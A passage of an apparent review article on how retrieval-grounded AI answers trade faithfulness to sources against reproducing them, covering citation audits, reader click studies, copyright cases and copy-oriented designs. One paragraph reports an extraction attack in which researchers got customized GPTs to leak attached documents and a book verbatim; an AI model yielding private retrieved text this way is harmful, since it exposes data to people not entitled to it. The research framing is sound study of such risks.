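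This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only four search engines. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one at least as strong about one time in 25. The correlation between BLEU and precision was 0.80, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Copying also doesn't explain the order of the engines very well. YouChat's supported sentences were closer to their sources than Perplexity's, yet its citations were less precise and its answers seemed more useful.

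Citation coverage, by contrast, rose with usefulness ratings among the three engines other than YouChat. The usefulness averages differ by only 0.28 points, so the clearest finding is that readers liked YouChat's answers even though citations fully supported only 11 percent of the sentences in them.

The later experiment by Worledge and colleagues suggests that the conflict between precision and usefulness can be avoided. Their entailed answers seemed more useful than the quoted ones, and precision stayed high. However, their standard for precision was easier to meet than that of Liu and colleagues. They counted a citation as precise if it supported any one claim in the sentence, while Liu and colleagues generally required it to support the whole sentence or supply a necessary part of that support.

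### Audits of newer systems

Newer systems still make many claims that their citations do not support, but the rates vary widely. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit from March and April 2026, found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of 98,020 claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found much weaker support when it tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations to real publications, 37 percent fully supported the claim, 47 percent partly supported it, and 16 percent pointed to the wrong paper. With a second judge model, the share pointing to the wrong paper was 11 percent.

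Several audits examine deep research systems, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and over 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. A reader who opens a link and sees a relevant headline could easily assume the claim is correct.

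The share of supported claims also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, it fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload.

Their scoring may exaggerate the problem because a language model judged each citation separately. When a sentence correctly combines information from two pages, both citations can fail. Reports based on more searches probably contain more such sentences, which would account for some of the decline. The choice of test also matters. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, and another on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

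In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, in which several models pass notes to one another before the last one writes the report. The systems had citation coverage of 59, 29 and 7 percent. The system with the lowest coverage often attached invented statistics to real sources, yet its reports scored about as well for quality as those of the system with 29 percent, so, as with YouChat, good ratings did not indicate reliable citations.

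Text with low coverage can still be true. In the best of the three systems, AI-Q, only about 31 percent of the errors in final reports were claims that the material the model had received did not support. The rest were citation errors, such as missing citations.

These audits did not measure how much the systems copied, so they cannot show whether the trade-off has become smaller since 2024. Hirsch and colleagues found errors in 0.9 percent of sampled sentences when a model in one system summarized a single document, compared with 62 percent when a model in another system summarized all the documents from a search together. The models also differed, and a weaker one made errors in 15 percent of its single-document summaries, but the gap still suggests that merging sources causes more errors than rewording one of them.

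The researchers then gave AI-Q's final model exact excerpts instead of another model's notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent and coverage from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, though with only 50 reports, chance could produce a coverage gain of about that size. The quality score hardly changed, since the final model could still reword the excerpts for the reader.

### Whether readers check

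A citation that is quick to check helps only if someone checks it. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, participants clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without an overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

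The 1 percent figure is probably a little low. The researchers counted only the first three cited links, and they collected the result pages in April, by which time some citations may have changed. Many people also had no particular reason to check, such as those who only wanted a film's release date.

In a small study, people rarely opened sources even when their task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references.

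Readers who do not check citations get the full benefit of a shorter, clearer answer and lose little if it takes longer to check. But they will not notice the answer's errors, such as a citation that supports only part of a sentence. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, this happened four times as often in entailed answers as in quoted ones.

Making sources easier to check might change this behavior. In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to highlight only the words needed to confirm an answer. For example, the ideal highlight for the year the Great Barrier Reef became a World Heritage Site covers the phrase with the date and an earlier clause that names the reef, but skips the rest of the sentence about threats to it. They compared the highlights with human-made ones and had GPT-4o judge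 them, but these scores do not show how much time readers would save.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface that lets readers expand a citation in small steps, from the claim to an excerpt and then to the evidence the excerpt cites. In a lab study, participants who used it corrected AI-generated claims substantially better than those who used a chatbot that answers questions about papers, and both groups put in about the same effort.

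## When copying or close summary becomes reproduction

Quoted answers are quicker to check than reworded ones, but they repeat more of someone else's writing. If the repeated text is long or distinctive, its owner may sue. In several pending cases, publishers and authors argue that a close summary can infringe their rights even if it repeats few exact phrases.

### Recited from memory or copied from a page

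A model can reproduce protected text by reciting a passage it memorized in training or by copying one from a page that the search system added to its prompt. The output can be identical, but copying from the prompt is much easier to detect, because a program can compare an answer with a handful of retrieved passages almost instantly. Checking for recitation requires searching the training data, which an operator who rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

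Chen and colleagues measured copying with CopyBench, their benchmark of copyrighted novels. In their 2024 tests, Llama 3 8B continued passages almost word for word 0.2 percent of the time, while the larger Llama 3 70B did so 10.5 percent of the time. The rate of non-literal copying, meaning the copying of events and characters, was 2.3 percent for the smaller model and more than twice that for the larger one. They also found that alignment training could reduce word-for-word copying while increasing non-literal copying.

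CopyBench measures what a model can recite when given the opening of a passage from a published novel, which is something people rarely ask for. Aerni and colleagues used more ordinary requests and found that up to 15 percent of the text from popular chatbots matched strings of at least 50 characters on the web. Some of those matches may not be copying, because 50 characters is only about nine words, which is sometimes just a common idiom.

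In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether models copy protected text from the prompt. They gave models excerpts from books, news articles, film scripts and software documentation, and asked them to do tasks such as repeating or translating the text. Models that refused to recite a protected text from memory reproduced it when it was in the prompt, even when it carried a copyright notice.

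People often ask chatbots to correct or translate their own writing, so a model that refused to repeat any text with a copyright notice would be useless to a novelist editing a chapter. The notice doesn't show whether the user has permission to copy the text. But in retrieval-grounded generation, the operator's system chooses the text and adds it to the prompt, and the user usually has no right to it. A model's refusal to recite a book from memory offers little protection once a search has found the same book online.

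### What the ChatGPT logs show

The largest count of verbatim copying in ordinary use comes from the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now hears the case together with those of other publishers and a group of authors. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. According to the trade publication PPC Land, OpenAI said in its brief that its expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, about one in 830,000 conversations. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words long.

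OpenAI also described experiments in which researchers on both sides tried to extract the publishers' works with prompts. All the figures in the table come from OpenAI, including those for the publishers' experts.

| Experiment | Size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | More than 68,000 outputs | No verbatim reproduction |
| OpenAI: adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of each work's content, on average |
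| Publishers: prompts that included tests of non-public models | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The low percentages in the last row could still represent many works. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, so if the 2.6 percent refers to all of them, the upper limit is about 280,000.

The rate of 24 in 20 million also depends heavily on the denominator, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with the news. OpenAI opposed handing over the logs, arguing that 99.99 percent of them were irrelevant to the publishers' claims, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. That would leave 2,000 relevant conversations, and 24 in 2,000 is 1.2 percent. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's characterization, so 1.2 percent is not a serious estimate,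 but it shows how far the rate could move. Wang also noted that OpenAI retains "tens of billions" of conversations. At the expert's rate, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions.

OpenAI has a filter meant to block the reproduction of protected text. Logs from after its introduction can be used to measure how often such text got past the filter, but the model produced it more often than that. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before the filter.

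The publishers' experts apparently used these too. OpenAI's brief also quotes the other side's rates, which range from 0.00011 percent for the Times and the Daily News group to 0.000002 percent for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so it must come from a larger sample. Elsewhere, the brief mentions 108 million conversations, the sum of the two sets.

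A count of verbatim passages also leaves out close paraphrases, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT recited a passage, copied it from a page it had fetched, or repeated text the user had pasted in.

The publishers reply that showing that recitation is rare does not settle the case. They argue that the defendants copied whole archives at five stages, including collecting the articles, training models on them and "grounding", the publishers' term for supplying retrieved articles to a model. Their brief seeks judgment on grounding and outputs against Microsoft alone, because they consider those issues unready for a decision against OpenAI until the court rules on a pending request for sanctions. They have therefore not yet made their full case about what ChatGPT shows users. The Times also argues that the companies built commercial substitutes for its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic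 NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*.

OpenAI answers the grounding claim by describing how ChatGPT browses the web. ChatGPT sends a query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, receives links and short snippets, and only then selects pages to fetch. OpenAI says that in more than 96 percent of the cases where the publishers say browsing made an infringing copy, ChatGPT received only Bing's snippets and never requested the page.

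OpenAI makes a similar argument in the authors' case. It says that at most 0.00007 percent of ChatGPT logs repeated text from the authors' books, and typically only a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026). OpenAI adds that the authors now complain about summaries instead. Even if its figures are right, they cover only repeated text, and a summary can infringe without repeating a sentence.

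### Facts are free and expression is protected

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to a telephone directory in *Feist* (1991) and held that the names and numbers in it were free to copy. The Court wrote that copyright "encourages others to build freely upon the ideas and information conveyed by a work". The US Department of Justice quotes this line in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which supports OpenAI in the New York cases. But the department limits its argument to training and notes that each stage may raise different legal questions.

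The drug trial's finding in the blood-pressure example is a fact that anyone may report, so Answer B ("Younger adults saw a benefit; patients over 65 did not") copies nothing that copyright protects. Suppose a journalist writes a long article about the trial that opens with a patient's morning routine, compares arteries to old garden hoses, and keeps the disappointing result for the end. Anyone may still report the finding, but the comparison and the choice and order of scenes may be protected. A summary that follows them closely could reproduce protected expression even if it changes every word.

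No fixed number of words is always safe to copy. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because the quotations came from the most important passages. OpenAI cites the Google Books litigation, in which the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16 percent of a book from Google's search tool and the appeals court still found fair use.

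Fair use is the US exception that allows some copying without permission. A court considers the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A generated answer that copies protected expression may therefore be lawful. But the market effect is a difficult factor for an answer engine, because its users want answers that save them from opening the article.

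### Whether rewording is enough

American judges have begun to apply these rules to generated summaries, with different results for different texts. In April 2025, Judge Stein considered short bullet-point summaries of articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting, one of the publishers suing OpenAI. He found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and were not substantially similar to them.

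In October 2025, Stein reached a different conclusion about novels. The authors' complaint included a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* that retold the plot and described the main characters. He refused to dismiss the claim because a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's output substantially similar to the authors' books.

These rulings are consistent if judged by what each summary took from its source. Bullet points about a news investigation mostly repeat events that the reporters discovered, while a plot summary repeats events that Martin invented. However, a detailed plot summary in new words could score lower on the usual overlap measures than a list of news facts, which has to repeat many names and dates.

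The Cohere case falls between the two. In February 2025, a group of publishers including *The Atlantic*, *Forbes* and *The Guardian* sued Cohere, whose Command R+ model Wallat and colleagues tested for misleading citations. The publishers allege that Cohere's system delivers copies of their articles, long excerpts and what they call "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025. The works were news, as in Stein's April ruling, but the publishers' examples followed the articles more closely, and she thought a jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the articles.

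Rewording helps avoid reproduction, but it helps less the more closely the new text follows the source. A system that extracts the main facts and presents them in its own order is safer than one that rewords an article paragraph by paragraph. The entailed answers that Worledge and colleagues tested are probably safer than full paraphrases, which have to keep all of the source's content.

All three rulings came at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Stein's October ruling and McMahon's ruling do not establish that the summaries infringed, and neither judge decided whether fair use would excuse them. Stein's April finding is stronger in one way, because it holds even if everything the Center alleged is true, but it covers only the summaries in that complaint.

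The publishers suing Cohere also say that it violates trademark law by attaching their names to invented text. In one of their examples, a user asked for a *Guardian* article about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel. Cohere's system produced a text under the newspaper's name that mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada. McMahon let the trademark claim proceed as well.

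An operator can therefore face legal claims both for copying a source and for distorting it. Reproducing the real *Guardian* article might infringe its copyright, and presenting a garbled version as the newspaper's work might infringe its trademark. Telling a model to reword more reduces the first risk but may increase the second.

Later rulings have not settled the question of summaries. Orders in August 2026 dismissed some claims by the Times and by Ziff Davis, another publisher, according to OpenAI's list of court filings, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Both suits continue. In September, Axios reported that Stein would probably decide in the coming months whether the Times case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

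### Szpunar's test in the European Union

A European case concerns more directly what a system may do with a retrieved article. Like Company, a Hungarian business that runs several websites, sued Google over answers that its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, gave between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the EU law involved. The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as being about chatbot responses that display text "partially identical" to a publisher's web page.

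Like Company relies on a right that a 2019 EU directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. The right does not cover single words or very short extracts.

The company's main example was an article about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes what happened when a user asked Gemini to summarize the article. Gemini's summary described plans for a pool 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep, holding 1,000 cubic meters of water, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures also don't fit together very well, because a pool of that size could hold up to 1,875 cubic meters.

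Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the CJEU, published his opinion on November 3, 2026. In his view, a chatbot's use of a retrieved article can infringe the publisher's right in either of two ways:

- **Unlawful access.** The chatbot gets to the article by circumventing an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall or a block on scraping.
- **Recognizable expression.** The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that someone who reads the answer no longer needs the original.

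The first way doesn't depend on the answer's wording. A system that bypasses a paywall can infringe through the copies it makes in the process, even if its answer only states a single fact in new words. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) calls these copies "technical reproductions", which are only sometimes freely permitted.

The second way requires an answer both to reuse the source's form of expression and to leave readers little reason to open the source. Suppose that the sentence about the blood-pressure trial came from a news article. An answer that quotes it exactly is recognizable, but a reader who wants the rest of the article still needs to open it. An answer that lists every fact from the article in plain new sentences may leave little reason to open it, but it doesn't reuse the article's form of expression. An answer that retells a long feature scene by scene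 meets both conditions. Paraphrase alone is no defense, as Rijo notes, but not every paraphrase is an infringement. An overlap score can help detect reused expression, but it can't show whether readers still have a reason to open the source.

Facts remain free to use. The CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that the right exists to protect investment in publishing, not to give publishers a monopoly on the news. Szpunar also considers training on protected works generally lawful under the EU's exception for text and data mining. He called the questions about training hypothetical in this case because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

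The dolphin summary probably does not infringe by his own test. It invents a pool and its critics, so much of its content did not come from any article, and a reader would still need the original to learn what the singer had proposed. Distortion can therefore help the operator's case, at least under this right, although it makes the answer worse for everyone else.

Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use by leaving their articles open to the public. OpenAI makes a comparable argument in New York, saying that publishers could have kept its browsing tool out with two lines in robots.txt, the file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid, and that the Times knew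 this for about a year before blocking the tool.

The opinion does not bind the CJEU, whose judges began deliberating after Szpunar delivered it. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, Kitson (2026) reports that the court usually follows such opinions and will rule in the coming months. The Budapest court will then have to apply the ruling to the facts and decide who wins.

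Some scholars doubt that this is a good case for setting rules. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, urged the CJEU to be cautious because the Hungarian court's request had confused chatbots, language models and search engines, and mixed questions about training with questions about answers. Szpunar partly dealt with this by treating training and answers separately. The society was more concerned that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators still lack a fair share of the money or a say in how companies use their work.

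At the hearing, one judge asked whether Google accepted that a language model might reproduce memorized text. Google's lawyer acknowledged that this could not be completely ruled out with a statistical system but said there was no evidence of it in this case, Hong reported for Courthouse News. Opinions differ on whether training itself involves reproduction. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, argue that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns. Szpunar thinks that it does involve reproduction, but of a kind that the law generally permits.

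### Credit, readers and private text

An answer can be legal and still treat its sources badly. A reporter may spend months establishing one fact, and a chatbot can then repeat it without naming the reporter or the newspaper. Copyright offers no remedy because it does not protect facts.

Even a verbatim copy may lack proper credit. The publishers in New York accuse OpenAI of removing copyright notices from their articles. As part of OpenAI's response, its expert reviewed 68 alleged cases of verbatim copying and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63. That may be a good reply to the charge of concealment, but it is weaker evidence of proper credit, because a user who asked for a *Times* article by name knows where the text came from whether or not the answer mentions it.

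Publishers also lose readers when an answer replaces a visit, which can happen even if the answer takes only facts. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when Google showed an AI Overview. They compared different searches, so some of the gap may come from differences in the questions. A randomized study cited by PPC Land avoids this problem, and it found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent.

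The evidence about chatbots is more contested. An economist working for OpenAI found that people who adopted ChatGPT did not visit the plaintiffs' websites any less. The publishers cite Microsoft records showing lower click-through rates for its Copilot chatbot than for ordinary Bing searches, but the figures are redacted in the public version of their brief. They also quote the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, as saying that Google scraped two pages for every visitor it sent to a site in 2015 and 18 in June 2025, while OpenAI scraped 1,500. These ratios show how little traffic publishers get for their pages, but they do not measure lost readers, because they would also rise if companies scraped more.

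Szpunar believes his test would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, since chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) points out a problem with this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Szpunar acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. A chatbot that loses one publisher can usually turn to another. Schrepel also counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source.

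Copying can also expose private documents. Many companies use retrieval-grounded generation to search emails, contracts or patient files, and a model that copies readily from its prompt may show this text to someone who isn't allowed to see it. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues attacked 25 customized versions of ChatGPT to which people had added their own documents. They got all 25 to leak text from those documents with at most two queries each. With 100 queries, they extracted 41 percent of a 77,000-word book verbatim.

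Retrieval can also protect some private text. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good and The Bad* that adding retrieved documents made models less likely to leak their training data but exposed the retrieved documents to attack.

Rewording often helps with copyright but does very little to protect privacy. If a patient's file contains the sentence "The biopsy confirmed lymphoma", an answer stating that the patient has cancer of the lymphatic system discloses the diagnosis just as fully, even though it shares almost none of the file's wording.

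## Designs that try to be faithful without reproducing

Some designs limit distortion by making the system copy more, and others limit reproduction by making it reword more. A few try to limit both by choosing the evidence or the final wording more carefully. Most of these designs improved what their developers measured, but few developers measured both distortion and reproduction.

### Returning only the source's words

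VerbatimRAG, an open-source framework, avoids rewording errors by not using a language model to write the answer. It retrieves passages, marks the parts relevant to the question, and shows the user only those parts. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied it to the ACL Anthology, a library of over 120,000 research papers on language technology. They describe the result as "hallucination-free".

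The system works in four steps:

1. A program converts each paper to text and cuts it at section boundaries into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters, with the section's title in front of each chunk.
2. A search finds the chunks that best match the query.
3. A small model reads the query together with each chunk and estimates the probability that each token is part of the evidence.
4. The program turns the likely tokens into spans. It joins spans that are at most 20 characters apart and drops those shorter than 10 characters, so that the reader does not get a scatter of fragments.

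The small model has 150 million parameters and was trained on about 21,000 query-chunk pairs in which a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, had marked the evidence.

To test the model, the researchers marked the evidence themselves in 100 query-chunk pairs, from 20 artificial queries with five chunks each. Only 47 of the chunks contained anything relevant. Precision is the share of extracted words that the researchers had marked, recall is the share of marked words that the model extracted, and F1 combines the two.

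| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 150-million-parameter model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select more text | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The small model had the best F1 of all the extractors tested, but about a third of the words it returned were not evidence, and it missed more than half of the evidence words. It returned nothing for 60 chunks, although only 53 were irrelevant, so it skipped at least seven relevant ones. Mistral returned nothing for only 35, so it extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant chunks.

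This kind of system makes errors in selecting text rather than in wording it. In the blood-pressure example, it could return Answer A, "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults", which stops before the age limit. If the whole sentence counted as evidence, Answer A would have 100 percent precision and 44 percent recall (seven of 16 words).

A single span is often not enough to confirm an answer. Chen and colleagues trained models to highlight the exact words that do so, and half of the 800 examples they annotated needed several separate fragments. Some of the questions were chosen because they require several facts, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

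The 54 percent figure is a rough estimate because deciding what counts as evidence in a research paper is hard even for specialists. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators reduced a 4,700-character chunk to one 92-character sentence but kept 76 percent of another chunk. Recski and colleagues say the difficulty of the task limited how well they could measure agreement between annotators. Some of the model's apparent errors may be choices that another expert would have made.

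They did not test whether researchers found the extracts useful. Readers in Worledge and colleagues' experiment rated plain extracts the least useful kind of answer. The design also reproduces more of its sources' wording than any other design, which is acceptable here because the library's licenses permit it.

### Training a model to copy

Long and colleagues wanted the accuracy of copied text in an answer that still reads well and addresses the question. They wrote three prompts that encourage copying to different degrees:

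- **CP-Order** has the model pick relevant sentences from the source and put them in a sensible order, without writing anything new.
- **CP-Link** also lets it write short transitions between the copied sentences.
- **CP-Refine** is the loop described earlier, in which one instance of the model writes and another criticizes until the answer copies enough.

The table gives DeepSeek-V3's averages over three sets of questions. The faithfulness score averages MiniCheck and AlignScore. The hallucination rating comes from a language model that compared answers in pairs, and a higher rating means fewer hallucinations. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2, an old language model, predicts the text, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

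| Prompt | Faithfulness | Hallucination rating | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 71.9 | 1477 | 42.6 |
| CP-Order | 91.0 | 1573 | 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 80.5 | 1390 | 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 1583 | 26.1 |

CP-Link again has a worse hallucination rating than the ordinary prompt, and CP-Order does not, so the transitions are probably the cause. For example, using "because" to join "The drug had no effect in older patients" to "A low-salt diet helped both groups" would invent a causal link, even though both halves are exact quotations. The paper describes CP-Link's answers as less fluent than CP-Order's, but its averages show this for only one of the four models.

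The researchers then trained smaller models to copy without a special prompt, and called the result CopyPasteLLM. For each of 365 questions with a source, they did the following:

1. Generate six answers, three with the copying prompts and three with ordinary ones.
2. Discard answers that score badly for faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency.
3. Have a language model rank the rest by how badly they hallucinate.
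4. If the dataset supplies a correct answer, add it to the end of the best copying answer, and add wrong answers to the other copying answers.
5. Pair the best answer with each of the others and train the model to prefer it, using DPO, as Context-DPO did.

Each question yields about five pairs. The fourth step is meant to teach the model both to copy text and to draw the right conclusion from it.

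CopyPasteLLM's best-known result is 92.8 percent accuracy on FaithEval's false-source problems, where the false answer is scored as correct. The table compares versions of Llama 3 8B, and its ConFiQA column gives the average score across that benchmark's three parts.

| Training method | Training examples | FaithEval | ConFiQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8% | 83.8% |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 89.8% |
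| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5% | 77.1% |

CopyPasteLLM had an advantage on FaithEval, because 241 of its 365 training examples came from there. Long and colleagues removed those from the test, but the remaining 759 problems are of the same kind. Context-DPO had the same kind of advantage on ConFiQA, where it won. ConFiQA allows a fairer comparison between CopyPasteLLM and ParamMute, since neither had trained on it. CopyPasteLLM did better, with far fewer training examples.

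In those 241 examples, the researchers added the false answer as the "correct" one. About two thirds of the training questions therefore taught the model to end with a false statement because the source contained it. The paper contrasts the result with GPT-4o's 47.5 percent on these problems, but answering truthfully lowers the score.

The accuracy figures also come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how faithful the model is when it writes a full answer. When the researchers let the models reason in writing and searched the output for the expected answer, CopyPasteLLM scored 37.2 percent on FaithEval and Context-DPO scored 36.7 percent. These scores are low partly because the expected answers are long and the test requires an exact match.

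Training also raised the average accuracy of three models from 90.3 to 95.7 percent when the sources were correct. The method is therefore promising for collections the operator trusts. The tests did not measure the legal risk of the copied text, or whether the model can still reject a bad page from the open web.

### What the probe shows

To find out why the training works, Long and colleagues built a probe that compares two runs of the model, one with the source and one without. At each step of the model's written reasoning, the probe records the most probable next tokens and the model's internal representation of them. Tokens that occur in the source count as contextual knowledge, and those the model prefers without the source count as parametric knowledge.

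CopyPasteLLM gave more weight to contextual tokens and less to parametric ones than the original model did. Its use of the source also peaked earlier in the answer. In a two-dimensional plot of the internal representations, those for parametric tokens had moved considerably, while those for contextual tokens had hardly moved. The researchers conclude that training mainly lowered the model's confidence in its own knowledge, without changing how it represents the source.

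This conclusion is less certain because the probe identifies contextual knowledge by matching words. A model that has learned to copy will favor the source's words whether or not it gives the source's claims more weight, and a correct paraphrase would not count as contextual. The researchers also did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed, as the ReDeEP experiments did with attention heads.

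Another suggested mechanism is that once a model has copied one word, some of its attention heads look up the word that followed it in the source, which makes the model more likely to copy that word too. Copying would then tend to continue once it starts, which would help faithfulness but also produce the long copied passages that worry copyright lawyers.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

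A system can also use exact extracts as notes and write the answer from them. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divided the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages it needs. A program searches for each one in the sources and discards any that it cannot find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
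3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group, with the sentences written so far in view. The group's passages become the citation for that sentence.

This design chooses the evidence before writing a claim, so a citation points to text that the model was told to use. A conventional system often writes the claim first and then looks for something to cite. The model also sees each passage highlighted within its document, so it can usually tell whom "he" refers to. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30 percent connected better to the surrounding text when the model could see the earlier sentences, mostly because it handled references to people and things better.

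The researchers used Google's Gemini and compared the method with one that writes the answer and its citations together but cites whole documents. They tested a version that combines the last two steps. The researchers timed annotators as they judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence. Fluency and helpfulness scores range from 1 to 5.

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check | Fluency | Helpfulness |
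| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | Whole documents cited | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Answering questions | Evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Summarizing several articles | Whole documents cited | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 4.7 | Not rated |
| Summarizing several articles | Evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 4.9 | Not rated |

Checking became much faster in both tasks, but support rose in one and fell in the other. Despite the fall, the summaries may have been no less faithful to their sources, because a short passage is a stricter test than a whole document. A correct detail from the next sentence counts as unsupported. Annotators judged 109 sentences unsupported, but the cited passages partly supported about 42 percent of them, and the missing details were often nearby in the source. The other sentences may contain real errors.

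Slobodkin and colleagues did not measure how much the answers copied from their sources. After copying out a passage, a model might repeat it in the final sentence, or it might merge several passages and reword them thoroughly. The results therefore don't show whether the answers to questions became more faithful at the same level of copying or simply copied more.

A model that chooses its evidence first can still choose badly. If it selected only the fragment in Answer A, it could write a misleading sentence that its citation supports. The separate steps also make the system slower and more expensive.

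Working in the same order could fix some faults in commercial products. Cohere's Command R+ sometimes seemed to choose citations by matching words after writing an answer, and the BBC and EBU found that the news assistants they tested altered quotations. If a program inserts each quotation directly from the stored source, the model cannot alter it, though it could still attribute the words to the wrong speaker.

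### Keeping the most reworded version that passes a check

A model can paraphrase the same source faithfully or unfaithfully, so a system can generate several versions and choose among them. Ladhak and colleagues already had four headlines for each of 200 Gigaword articles, one from each of the models they had trained to copy different amounts. They first estimated how well a perfect chooser would do by using the human judgments to pick the most faithful headline for each article. When headlines tied, they picked the one that copied least.

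This "oracle" reached 98 percent faithfulness, compared with 83.3 percent for the ordinary baseline, and it copied less. For nearly every article, at least one of the four models had written a headline that the annotators accepted.

A real system has no human judgments to consult, so the researchers trained a selector:

1. They took the FactCC classifier and trained it further on the human judgments of the 800 headlines. Each headline got its score from a version of the classifier that had not trained on that headline.
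2. They chose a threshold score above which a headline counts as faithful.
3. For each article, the selector keeps the headline with the lowest copy coverage among those above the threshold.

The last column of the table gives each system's effective faithfulness, using straight lines between the four points of the earlier curve.

| System | Coverage | Faithful | Effective faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
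| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 |
| Selector with a stricter threshold | 79.9% | 88.0% | +0.1 |
| Oracle | 63.6% | 98.0% | +16.9 |

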